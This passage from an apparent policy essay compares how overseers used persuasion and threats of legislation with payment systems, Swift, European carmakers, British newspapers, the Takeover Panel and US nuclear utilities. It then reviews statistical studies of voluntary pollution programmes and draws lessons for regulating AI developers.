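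By 2005 the government had still not passed the law. The Office of Fair Trading, the competition authority, was chairing a task force of operators, trade associations and users, with the Bank as an observer. Parliament did not create a competition regulator for payment systems until 2013. In the meantime, an operator that feared such a law had a reason to stay on good terms with the Bank, which was warning the government about the risks. The threat may have helped the Bank's work on safety, although ministers had made it for another purpose. The Bank's account does not describe the operators' motives.

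### The financial crisis and the Banking Act 2009

The Bank raised some of the systems' grades in its report for 2008. Britain's main payment systems kept working that autumn after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. This counts in favour of the systems' design, but it is weak evidence for oversight by persuasion, because the main payment systems also kept working in countries whose central banks had statutory powers.

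By then the government had decided to legislate. On 30 January 2008, the Treasury, the FSA and the Bank published proposals for financial reform that included a law on payment-system oversight. But Clifford Chance's *Payment systems and collateral* (2008), a law firm's briefing for clients, pointed to the many European laws that already burdened the payments business and questioned whether more regulation was strictly necessary.

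The authorities explained their plans further in July, in HM Treasury's *Financial stability and depositor protection* (2008). They wanted to give the Bank more statutory responsibilities and tools so that it could fully carry out its role in financial stability. The events they described as background to the reforms had little to do with payment systems. Credit markets had seized up in summer 2007, and Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied on those markets for funding, could no longer finance itself. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

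The rescue also gave the government a deadline. Parliament had passed an emergency act to deal with Northern Rock, and its main powers were due to lapse in February 2009. Ministers included the payment-system powers in the bill they prepared as a permanent replacement, which Parliament passed as the Banking Act 2009. As in the United States, the law followed a crisis elsewhere in finance, and payment operators' conduct between 1997 and 2007 could have had little effect on it.

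The explanatory notes to Part 5 of the Act justify the new powers on the grounds that problems in a payment system could damage the rest of the financial system, and through it businesses and consumers. They present the law as formalising a role the Bank already had. They also allow the Bank to continue informal oversight where it thinks this appropriate. The statutory regime covers only systems that the Treasury has recognised, so a smaller system could still be overseen by persuasion alone.

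On 4 August 2009 the Bank gained the power to gather information that it had previously obtained through contracts and goodwill. Its other powers came into force on 31 December. Under *Part 5 Inter-Bank Payment Systems*, the Bank can direct the operator of a recognised system to take or refrain from an action, or to meet a particular standard, but it must notify the Treasury first. Under other sections it can publish an operator's failings, impose a fine, ban individuals from management and, in serious cases, order the operator to close. The Bank thus gained most of the intermediate steps it had lacked between persuasion and the drastic last resort.

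The Act also lets the Treasury protect an operator from claims for damages over anything it does to comply with a direction, unless the operator acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. An operator that makes the same change voluntarily has no such protection if one of its users loses money and sues. A firm might therefore prefer an order to a request even when it agrees with the overseer about what needs doing.

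The standards changed much less than the powers. The Bank of England kept the ten Core Principles and added four on business risk, dependence on other infrastructure, indirect participants and outsourcing. Haldane and Latter had raised several of these subjects in 2005, when they warned about tiering and systems that shared the same technology or message supplier. Operators need only "have regard to" the principles, so even under the statute the principles serve as guidance, and the Bank uses directions and its other powers to bind operators.

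The Bank can also charge recognised operators for their supervision. HM Treasury's *Recognised Payment Systems and Digital Settlement Asset Service Providers Fee Regime Consultation* describes fees that cover the Bank's costs, on a scale that the Treasury sets. An overseer without statutory powers usually has to find the money for its experts elsewhere, so its capacity depends on someone else's budget.

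### The European Central Bank's regulation of 2014

The European Central Bank (ECB) moved from persuasion to binding rules without waiting for a parliament. Its statute, which is part of the European Union's treaties, allows it to make regulations on payment systems, and on 3 July 2014 it adopted one on systemically important payment systems. When an overseer can make the rules itself, a firm has much less reason to doubt that a rule will follow if it refuses to cooperate.

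The regulation took most of its content from the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, which international committees of central banks and securities regulators had published in 2012 to replace the Core Principles and similar lists. The ECB copied the relevant principles almost word for word. This turned expectations into enforceable duties, with little change in what a well-run system had to do.

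Koen Van den Heuvel, a member of the Belgian parliament, gave one explanation for the change in a later bill on Swift, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Van den Heuvel, 2024). He wrote that the ECB had acted because oversight based on goodwill had reached its limits for some infrastructures and had not always secured compliance in an efficient and robust way. Central banks rarely admit this about their own work. But he was writing ten years after the event, in the explanatory memorandum to a bill that extends legal powers, and he did not name the systems that fell short or the standards they missed.

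Belgium had done the same on a smaller scale. A law of March 2017 made some of the international principles binding on the largest processors of card and other payments. The law gave the overseer's expectations legal force, but the companies still did not need a licence and were not regulated as banks.

### How central banks oversee Swift

Swift sends payment instructions but does not hold or move the money. It is neither a bank nor a payment system, so much of the law for those businesses does not apply to it. Yet banks and payment systems across the world depend on its messages, and a long failure would leave many of them unable to exchange payment instructions.

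Nikolaï Boeckx, head of Swift oversight at the National Bank of Belgium, describes in Financial Forum how central banks oversee the company. The central banks of the G10, a group of leading industrial countries, formalised the arrangement in 1997. The National Bank of Belgium leads it because Swift has its headquarters at La Hulpe, near Brussels. Ten other national central banks and the ECB take part directly.

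The arrangement is based on a set of memoranda. Swift has signed one with the National Bank of Belgium, which has signed another with each of the other central banks. Through the National Bank of Belgium, the Bank of Japan, for example, can get information about a Belgian company over which it has no authority. By signing its memorandum, Swift also agreed to the terms of its own oversight, which the British operators had not done in the 1997 memorandum.

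The work passes through four groups. The Technical Group examines Swift's operations in detail. The Oversight Group, made up of more senior officials, sets strategy and makes decisions. The Executive Group then presents conclusions and recommendations to Swift's board and management. The wider Oversight Forum discusses the findings and priorities with central banks from more G20 countries, which qualify partly by their share of Swift's traffic.

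In place of the Core Principles, the overseers use five High-Level Expectations:

1. Swift identifies and manages its risks.
2. It keeps information secure.
3. Its services are reliable and can recover from disruption.
4. It plans its technology ahead.
5. It communicates well with its users about risk.

According to Boeckx, the expectations give the overseers and Swift a common language, but the overseers can also raise other subjects with Swift's managers and internal auditors. The expectations are as broad as the Core Principles, so the Technical Group has to turn them into specific recommendations before the Executive Group can put anything to Swift's board.

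Swift's ownership gives the overseers influence beyond their written agreements with it. Banks own the cooperative and use its services, and several of the overseeing central banks also supervise banks. One of the overseers may therefore supervise the large bank that employs a Swift director. Swift also has little reason to fear losing business to a less careful rival, since few of its customers could easily switch.

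### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to Swift to send false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They tried to take almost $1 billion from the central bank's account there. The New York Fed stopped most of the orders, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines.

The thieves had exploited weak security at one of Swift's customers, where Swift's overseers had no direct role, rather than breaking into Swift's central network. But banks act on Swift messages because they trust the sender's identity, so one customer's poor security endangered the others.

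Swift responded with its Customer Security Programme. It published a list of security controls, made some of them mandatory, and required every customer to declare each year whether it complied. It also reserved the right to tell supervisors which customers had made no declaration. In effect, Swift began to oversee its customers much as the central banks oversaw Swift, by setting standards, relying heavily on self-assessment and turning to bodies with legal powers when a customer would not cooperate.

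The programme became part of the central banks' work, and Boeckx lists it among the subjects of the Oversight Forum. But Swift's business depends on banks trusting its messages, and a well-publicised theft of $81 million gave it a strong commercial reason to act whatever the overseers wanted, so the programme is not a clear success for persuasion. The theft also exposed a gap in the arrangement, because four groups of central bankers could watch Swift closely while a serious risk grew at its customers.

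In 2018 the International Monetary Fund, after reviewing Belgium's financial system, advised the country to add to its powers over Swift.

### The Belgian law on financial messaging

Before the bill reached parliament, Boeckx wrote that the overseers wanted to put some of their expectations into law as a "legal backstop", after first agreeing on the content in the Oversight Group. Van den Heuvel and other members of parliament introduced the bill on 18 December 2024, with technical help from the overseers, and Belgium adopted the law in May 2025. An overseer that cannot legislate can still do much of the preparatory work for a law, which makes a threat of regulation more believable.

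The first reason for the law was the age of the existing standards. Swift's overseers had last carried out a major review of the arrangement in 2005. Since then, other authorities had issued new guidance on cyber security, and the European Union had passed a regulation on digital resilience for the whole financial sector. The overseers went almost twenty years without a major revision, even though soft law can be quick to amend. Their need for consensus among a dozen central banks may partly explain this.

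The sponsors also wanted Swift to meet conditions equivalent to those that other important financial companies faced, and they wanted a legal safety net, although they did not describe any recommendation that Swift had refused. Van den Heuvel presents the bill as a "strengthened" form of the existing oversight, with the same aims and working groups. The central banks would continue to seek agreement with one another and with Swift, but the National Bank of Belgium would be able to enforce the basic requirements.

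The bill's main test covers any financial messaging provider established in Belgium that handles more than a set number of transactions in a calendar year, without naming Swift. Such a provider does not need a licence, but it must meet conditions on how it runs its business. The final chapters task the National Bank of Belgium with supervising compliance and define the measures it can impose.

To write those conditions, the drafters selected the nine international principles that suited a messaging company, including those on governance, operational risk and access. They left out principles about risks that such a company hardly runs. The governance principle deliberately avoids prescribing a single structure, because company law and ownership differ between countries. That is reasonable in a standard that an overseer and a firm will discuss, but it leaves a court very little to enforce.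 The drafters therefore adapted detailed governance rules from Belgian banking law for messaging companies. They took much of the wording on cyber security from the European regulation on digital resilience.

The same problem would arise if a legislature wanted to make AI companies' safety standards binding. A statement that developers should manage severe risks responsibly may be a good basis for discussion, but a statute has to define what counts as a failure. Belgium could draw on banking rules that regulators had used for years, and on two decades of close contact between the overseers and a single company.

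The history of Swift also fits poorly with the simplest model of voluntary compliance, in which firms cooperate only to avoid a law. According to the overseers' accounts, Swift cooperated and still became subject to a binding law, much as Britain's payment operators had. Swift's owners may have misjudged the chance of a law. More plausibly, they had other reasons to cooperate, because they used the service themselves, depended on its reputation and had to deal with the same central banks in the rest of their business. An overseer of AI developers has fewer such ties to them, so it would have to rely more on the threat of a law.

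## Case histories of threatened industries: cars, newspapers, takeovers and nuclear power

The overseers of Swift and of Britain's payment systems rarely said in public what would happen if firms refused to comply, but officials and ministers made explicit threats to European carmakers and British newspapers, with deadlines. London's takeover business and the American nuclear industry set up their own oversight bodies, which firms obeyed for decades.

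### European carmakers

In June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers set a goal of cutting the average new car's emissions from 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 1995 to 120 grams by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. They asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to negotiate an agreement with ACEA, the association of European car manufacturers. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructs the talks from ACEA papers and the archives of PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën cars. The public archives are still closed, so this account comes mostly from the industry's side.

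The Commission's departments disagreed. The environment department wanted taxes or sanctions, but member states had twice turned down its tax proposals. The industry department preferred a deal and told ACEA privately that it would reconsider the 120-gram goal if manufacturers could show that the goal was impossible. In 1997 ACEA offered 155 grams by 2005, a cut of 9.5%. That figure was based on an outdated test, and was equivalent to 169 grams on the new one. The Commission dismissed the offer as business as usual and warned that, if the talks failed, legislators would decide how much each company had to cut.

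That winter the ministers set a deadline of March 1998, after which the Commission was to propose a binding law quickly. On 18 February, at a workshop in Strasbourg, the Commission showed the companies what such a law might contain, including sales bans and fines for models that used a lot of fuel. It also let them know that it would accept nothing weaker than 140 grams. Twenty days later ACEA offered 140 grams by 2008, a cut of 25% from 1995.

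Milor concludes that the manufacturers accepted the agreement as the lesser evil. They especially feared the European Parliament, which favoured a limit of 90 grams and which Renault complained nobody could control. Parliament's involvement made refusing the agreement riskier, because it was likely to make any law harsher than the Commission intended.

In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission threatened to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, judged mainly by whether the average had reached 165 to 170 grams by 2003. It would not act if it was satisfied that the failure was beyond ACEA's control. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers' associations, which by Milor's account could either volunteer or face a law, then promised 140 grams by 2009.

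The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the average CO2 emissions of each association's new cars in grams per kilometre.

| Year | European (ACEA) | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 |
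| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

By 2000, ACEA had reached the range set for 2003. But the range was a lenient test, since steady cuts from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have brought the average to about 158 in 2003. ACEA passed its only interim check while behind that pace. Over the next three years its average fell by less than 3 grams, while the Japanese average fell by more than 10. The Japanese had started higher and may have had easier cuts to make. Still, both groups faced much the same threat, so the threat alone can't explain the difference.

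The promise was also collective. ACEA reported one average for its members because the makers of large German cars feared that company figures would single them out for blame. The manufacturers could not easily divide the work among themselves, since the Commission's competition department had told them that this would be illegal. A company could therefore do little, unnoticed, and rely on the others to meet the target, which is the free-riding that Dawson and Segerson's model predicts. The World Resources Institute complained in *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* that investors could not see what the target would cost each company.

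The Commission had staked its reputation on the agreement, which gave it a reason to delay declaring failure. More than halfway through the agreement, Just Auto's *Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal* quoted an anonymous Commission source who said colleagues widely expected the industry to miss its target but that it was "politically incorrect to say it". The source guessed 145 to 148 grams for 2008, but the actual figure was higher.

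In February 2007, before the target date, the European Commission turned to legislation. Its *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) reported that the average new car emitted 163 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2004 and stated that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed". ACEA's new cars averaged 152.3 grams in 2008, nearly three-quarters of the promised cut. Switzerland's car importers missed a similar target for the same year, according to Quandt's *Voluntary approaches in climate policy* (2010).

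The law followed in April 2009. It set an industry average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars. Under the penalties listed in the European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009), a manufacturer 5 grams over its target would at first owe €235 for every new car, and €475 from 2019. A manufacturer selling a million cars a year would therefore owe €235 million annually, rising to €475 million.

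The threat was real but slow to take effect. No manufacturer faced a binding limit until 2012, fourteen years after the deadline that had frightened them all. The carmakers' bargain looks like the one in Glachant's model, where firms postpone the law by signing. But PSA's internal papers show that it still expected a quick law after 1998 if the industry acted in bad faith, and the Commission did turn a 2001 agreement on pedestrian safety into law after only two years.

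ACEA's average fell by almost 15 grams between 2006 and 2009, five times as much as in the previous three years. ICCT, a transport research group, attributes this drop to the switch to binding rules. But the financial crisis also pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) cites record oil prices and new national taxes as well. Transport & Environment is a campaign group that had long wanted the law, so it had no interest in overstating these other causes.

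The same group's *Car industry progress on climate grinds to a halt* repeats a remark by DaimlerChrysler's head of research, Thomas Weber. He reportedly told a trade paper that Mercedes had a fuel-saving system ready when it launched a small car three years earlier, but held it back because "no one asked for it". If that is right, eight years under the threat of a law had not been enough to make Mercedes sell a technology it had already finished.

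### British newspapers

In April 1989 the British government asked a committee under the barrister David Calcutt to examine press intrusion into private lives. Two backbench bills, one on privacy and one on a right of reply, had won cross-party support. While the committee was at work, reporters walked into the hospital room of Gorden Kaye, a well-known actor, which gave the public a familiar example of such intrusion.

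Calcutt's committee reported in June 1990. Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates, sets out the terms that the Home Secretary, David Waddington, offered the newspapers. They had twelve months to set up a Press Complaints Commission (PCC), which would judge complaints under a code of practice. The government would review the PCC's performance after it had run for eighteen months. If individual newspapers flouted its rulings, Parliament would put the PCC on a statutory basis. If the industry failed to set up the PCC, or the system broke down more generally, a tribunal under a judge would take over, with power to award compensation and block publication.

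Waddington called this "positively the last chance" for the industry. Labour, then in opposition, endorsed the plan and the threat. The threat was unusually complete, with a deadline, a review date and two graded penalties. The Labour MP Joe Ashton still predicted that the tabloids would laugh at it.

The publishers took the deadline seriously. *An industry in a panic*, a history of the period, quotes an October 1990 trade paper that admired the "bravado appeal" of defying the government but told editors the argument was lost. The PCC opened on 1 January 1991, almost six months before the deadline.

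Ministers asked Calcutt to do the promised review, and Calcutt (1993) concluded in *Review of Press Self-Regulation* that the PCC was not an effective regulator. The industry had set it up, financed it, dominated it and written its code. Defenders of the PCC argued that two years was too short a trial, but Calcutt replied that the press had known what its last chance required and had presumably gone as far as it was willing to go. He recommended the statutory tribunal, now with power to impose fines.

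The government agreed with Calcutt's criticism of the PCC but declined to set up the tribunal he proposed. Six days after he submitted the review, the minister responsible, Peter Brooke, told the House of Commons that the PCC was neither effective nor truly independent. But a statutory press regulator would be a constitutional departure, and the government was "extremely reluctant" to create one (Hansard, 1993). Labour had changed its mind too, and its spokeswoman Ann Clwyd rejected the tribunal as censorship by government appointees. The threat of 1990 had depended on agreement between the parties, and by 1993 neither front bench wanted to carry it out.

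Brooke did accept the case for new criminal offences against bugging and trespass by journalists, but the government dropped those as well in July 1995. It asked the PCC to improve its code and to compensate victims from a fund paid for by the industry (Goldberg, 1995, *Government's Paper on Privacy and Media Intrusion Published*). Ministers repeated that they had not ruled out legislation, and their own backbenchers jeered, according to The Independent. A Labour peer accused the Home Secretary of vetoing the offences for fear of offending newspapers before an election. The accusation came from a political opponent, and there was a respectable argument against letting any public body stop a newspaper from printing. Whatever the government's motive, publishers had good reason to think a law was now less likely.

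The PCC did change a little. Law Gazette notes that it strengthened its majority of members from outside the industry during 1993, while the government was still undecided. Pressure seems to have reformed the institution more readily than it changed what newspapers printed.

Press regulation became an issue again in 2011, when it emerged that the News of the World had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl, Milly Dowler. The prime minister set up a public inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson. Just before Leveson reported, Gardner (2012) advised readers in *We must have statutory regulation* to go back to Calcutt's review of nearly twenty years before. Leveson recommended an independent self-regulator and a separate body, backed by statute, to check that the regulator met certain standards.

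This time Parliament did pass a law. A royal charter of 2013 created a panel to approve press regulators, and section 40 of a new act gave publishers a financial reason to join an approved one. A publisher that stayed outside would normally have to pay the other side's legal costs in a privacy or libel case, even if it won. Most national newspapers set up their own regulator, IPSO, and never sought approval for it. They could safely ignore section 40 even after it became law, because it still needed a minister's signature to take effect. Ministers never brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

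### The London Takeover Panel

For almost forty years, companies generally did as the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers told them, although neither the Panel nor the City Code it administered had any legal force until 20 May 2006 (Lawyers Weekly, 2006). City of London institutions set up the Panel in 1968 after a series of bitter takeover fights. The Code set a timetable for bids, required bidders to treat shareholders equally and stopped directors from blocking a bid without a shareholder vote.

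The Panel relied mainly on discussion, followed by private and then public censure. Its last resort was "cold-shouldering", in which the rest of the City refused to do business with the offender, according to Moneyterms' *Takeover Panel*. A bidder for a large company needs banks, brokers and lawyers. Those advisers expected to appear before the Panel again on the next bid, and no bank wanted to risk that relationship for one client. Cold-shouldering penalised only the offender, whereas a new statute would have affected other firms too, and it took effect during the bid, when it did the most harm to the offender.

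The Panel had some legal backing. By the early 2000s the FSA, the financial regulator, forbade banks and brokers to act for a bidder they had good reason to think would break the Code. The Panel could not give a bidder orders, but the bidder's advisers could lose their licences for ignoring the Panel.

Parliament put the Panel into law because a 2004 European Union directive on takeovers required each member state to give its takeover authority a legal basis, not because the Panel had failed. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) cite the directive as the reason for the change and stress that the Panel would keep considerable autonomy over its constitution and appointments.

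The Panel was more worried about what a statute might damage. Takeover Panel's *PCP 2005/5* (2005) listed what the Panel wanted to keep, including its independence and its existing relationship with the firms it regulated. The Panel particularly feared tactical litigation. A company resisting a bid can gain weeks by going to court, and the bid may collapse in that time whatever the judge eventually decides. Courts could already review the Panel's decisions, but more legal duties would create more grounds for challenge. In return, the statute gave the Panel power to order compensation and to ask a court to enforce its rulings.

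An overseer of AI developers has no equivalent of the City to call on. Developers do depend on a small number of chip suppliers and cloud companies, but some of those companies own large stakes in developers or build frontier models themselves. They would have a conflict of interest if the overseer asked them to cold-shoulder a developer.

### American nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the owners of every other American reactor. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The utilities feared what the public and the government would do to the whole industry after a second accident. They were not trying to avoid regulation altogether, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, already had the power to close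 their plants.

NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls INPO's structure unique. The utilities oversee INPO, yet they gave it ample authority to press any one of them for changes, because they recognised that one company's mistakes would affect them all. Devanney, a critic of the NRC who writes about nuclear costs, points to a more concrete reason, which is that the Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners share the bill for a serious accident at any plant. Devanney adds that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside it would find it almost impossible to buy insurance.

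INPO sends teams of experienced operators to each plant and writes up the weaknesses they find. It scores each site from one, the best, to four. An INPO executive told the American Nuclear Society, in the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), that between visits INPO collects data on equipment, power output and incidents, and companies can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry's. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, said in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

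INPO does not publish the scores. Instead, according to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, it gathered the chief executives of the member companies in a closed meeting each year and told them how every plant had done. A chief executive whose plant came near the bottom heard this in front of the only people who fully understood what it meant, and who would share the consequences of an accident. Secrecy made it easier for plant staff to be frank with inspectors, but it also means that outsiders cannot check whether the scores are fair or whether the companies act on them.

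Rees also found a limit to peer pressure. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the two most senior executives left in 1988. In Rees's view, INPO could be friendly and private because everyone knew the NRC could step in.

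The United States has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since INPO began work. This is limited evidence of INPO's effect, because serious accidents are rare anyway. If they normally happened once every 25 years, the industry would still have about a 15% chance of going the 47 years from Three Mile Island to 2026 without another by luck alone. Broader measures of safety and reliability have also improved, but *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities' own safety culture and the NRC as well as INPO. NEI cannot separate INPO's contribution from the others, and an outsider is unlikely to be able to either.

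Several companies planning new kinds of reactor are now reluctant to join INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. The utilities that founded INPO already had billions of dollars invested in working plants. A start-up without a working reactor has much less to lose from someone else's accident and may see INPO mostly as a cost. The same problem could arise in AI, where a new company can reach the frontier within a few years, long before it has much stake in the industry's reputation.

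### Triggers, deadlines and follow-through

| | Cars | Newspapers | Takeovers | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | European Commission, with ministers and Parliament behind it | Home Secretary, with opposition support | City institutions, later backed by the financial regulator | Other utilities, insurers and the NRC |
| Trigger | Climate goals | Press intrusion | Bitter takeover fights | Three Mile Island |
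| Deadline | March 1998 to agree, 2008 to deliver | 12 months to set up the PCC, review after 18 months' work | None | None |
| What a refusal would bring | A binding emissions law | A statutory tribunal | Loss of City advisers | Costly or unavailable insurance, in the end closure |
| Follow-through | Yes, in 2009 | No in 1993 or 1995, half-heartedly in 2013 | Law in 2006, for another reason | The NRC closed Peach Bottom in 1987 |
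| What the industry did | Signed, then fell short | Set up a weak PCC | Largely obeyed | Joined and accepted inspection |

A scandal or an accident came first in three of the four cases. The exception was the car industry, which had no new scandal in 1997, but European governments were making climate promises at the Kyoto conference that December and needed help keeping them. A threat of regulation depends on politicians' attention, so an overseer who wants to use one may have to wait for an event that attracts it and then move fast.

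Short deadlines worked well for getting a formal response. ACEA offered to cut another 29 grams within three weeks of the Strasbourg workshop, and the newspapers set up a new institution in about six months. But the carmakers' deadline for results was ten years away, and the newspapers had no measurable result to deliver. Overseers of AI developers should expect the same pattern. A company can publish a safety framework by a given date without much difficulty, and doing so is little evidence of how it will act when a safeguard threatens to delay a product.

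Having a public number helped regulators follow through on the threat to carmakers, because anyone could see that emissions of 152 exceeded the target of 140, whereas people could argue for years about whether the PCC was effective. But this cannot fully explain the different outcomes, since the British government agreed that the PCC was ineffective and still refused to act. The larger difference was political. A press law offended a constitutional principle, and the politicians who would have had to vote for it depended on newspapers for their coverage. Emissions limits raised no constitutional objection, and the European Parliament had wanted them all along. Before making a threat, an overseer would do well to ask whether the legislature will still want the law in three years.

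Conduct held up best where an individual firm that refused to comply could be penalised soon, without any new law. A bidder could lose its advisers in the middle of a bid, and a utility could lose its insurance or its licence. In both industries, the people applying the pressure understood the work and expected to deal with the firm again. The carmakers and newspapers faced a distant penalty that would fall on good and bad performers alike. The comparison suggests that threatening a statute is a rather poor way to change daily conduct, though it can be a good way to get firms to negotiate.

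### The trouble with famous cases

These four cases can suggest an explanation but cannot test it, because they differ in too many ways at once. Takeovers involved a small community in one city, and nuclear power involved a licensing agency. Those facts might explain their better records, but more detail about the cases would not show whether they do.

Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose governments threaten 100 industries, and 70 quietly comply while 30 hold out, 10 of them spectacularly. Historians and inquiries will write about the 10, and their readers will conclude that threats fail. Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are, because regulators and trade associations like to publicise voluntary schemes that worked, and nobody holds an inquiry into an industry that ignored a vague warning and faced no consequences.

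Even a well-documented case lacks a comparison case. Milor shows from company letters that fear of a law moved ACEA from 155 grams to 140, which is about as close to direct evidence of motive as such research gets. But the letters can't show what the cars of 2008 would have emitted if ACEA had never signed, since fuel prices, taxes and the spread of diesel engines would have changed emissions anyway.

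## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in industry

Unlike case histories, statistical studies can compare hundreds of firms, some of which joined a voluntary programme and some of which did not, to see which group improved more. Many of these studies examine pollution from American chemical plants, because the data are unusually good. Since 1987, most sizeable factories have had to report their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they have joined a programme. The EPA publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers do not have to rely on a programme's own account of its success.

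### Selection bias

Firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members may already differ from non-members when they join. Suppose a programme has no effect, and that modernising plants cut their pollution by 10% a year and older plants by 2%, whether or not they join. If modernising plants make up 80% of members but only 20% of non-members, members will cut pollution by 8.4% a year and non-members by 3.6%, and the programme will appear very effective.

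This error is called selection bias, and it can make a programme look better or worse than it is. Companies with dirty plants have more to gain from looking respectable, so they may be keener to join. If their pollution is hard to reduce, members will improve slowly even when the programme helps. If they have not yet made the cheap and easy cuts, members will improve quickly even when the programme has no effect.

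One remedy is to compare each firm with itself before and after it joined. This removes the effect of any constant difference between firms, such as an awkward site, but is of little use if few firms join or leave during the study. Another is to find something that led firms to join but did not otherwise affect their pollution, which statisticians call an instrument. Good instruments are rare, and no test can prove that an instrument did not affect pollution in some other way.

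### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The 33/50 programme was named after its goals, a 33% cut from 1988 levels by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995 (*A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, Resources). Companies that declined faced no penalty. Innes and Sam (2008) quote an EPA document that calls participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that joining would not change how much attention a company got from inspectors.

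Releases of the 17 chemicals had halved by 1994, a year ahead of target, but this drop is poor evidence that the programme worked. It was measured from 1988, so it included three years of cuts that companies made before the EPA invited any of them to join. Two of the chemicals also damaged the ozone layer, and federal law was already phasing them out.

In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon made an early attempt to isolate the programme's own effect on firms in the chemical industry. They estimated what made a firm likely to join and adjusted for it when comparing participants with non-participants. Firms joined partly for public recognition, and partly to avoid liabilities and the costs of complying with mandatory rules. After the adjustment, participants still reduced their releases by significantly more than non-participants between 1991 and 1993, though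 they fell short of the programme's goals.

In a 2007 paper, Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna found a much smaller effect, crediting the programme with only a very small share of the reductions at participating plants. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) returned to the question with plant-level data from the mandatory inventory. They had good reason to prefer these data to companies' own claims, since other researchers had found that companies' voluntary greenhouse gas reports to the government might be no more than greenwash. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this work among the studies that find such programmes ineffective at best, and remark that each side of the debate argues with equal conviction.

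The disagreement continued in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012), which covers 1988 to 1995. Earlier studies had often treated every plant of a participating company as a participant. If a company enrols two of its four equally large plants, and those two cut an extra 10%, this method shows an extra cut of only 5%. When Bi and Khanna recorded participation plant by plant, participants reduced their releases significantly faster, and the effect was smaller when they used company-level records.

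The more detailed data do not settle whether the programme caused the cuts, because a company can enrol the plants where it already intends to make them. A fair reading is that 33/50 may have sped up some reductions, though estimates of how much depend heavily on the method, and that the halving of releases greatly overstates what the programme achieved.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's own programme had more of the features of regulation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public came to distrust chemical companies in general. The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats the programme as an attempt to protect a reputation that all the firms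 shared, which tempted each firm to leave the work to the others.

The best-known study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), describes six codes containing more than 100 management practices, none of which set a level of emissions. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

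To compare plants, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would pollute, and scored each plant by how far it differed from that estimate. They found that large, well-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as were companies whose plants polluted more than expected.

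From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. The difference was small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that test included few changes in membership because most members had belonged from the start.

King and Lenox's other comparison, of total toxic emissions before and after the programme began, is more damaging to Responsible Care. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by less than 2 points among members. This gap remained when they compared each firm with itself. They suggest that the programme may have helped most by turning attention to the companies outside it. They also allow that the gap may have arisen because members reported their early emissions more carefully,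 looked dirtier as a result and had less room to improve.

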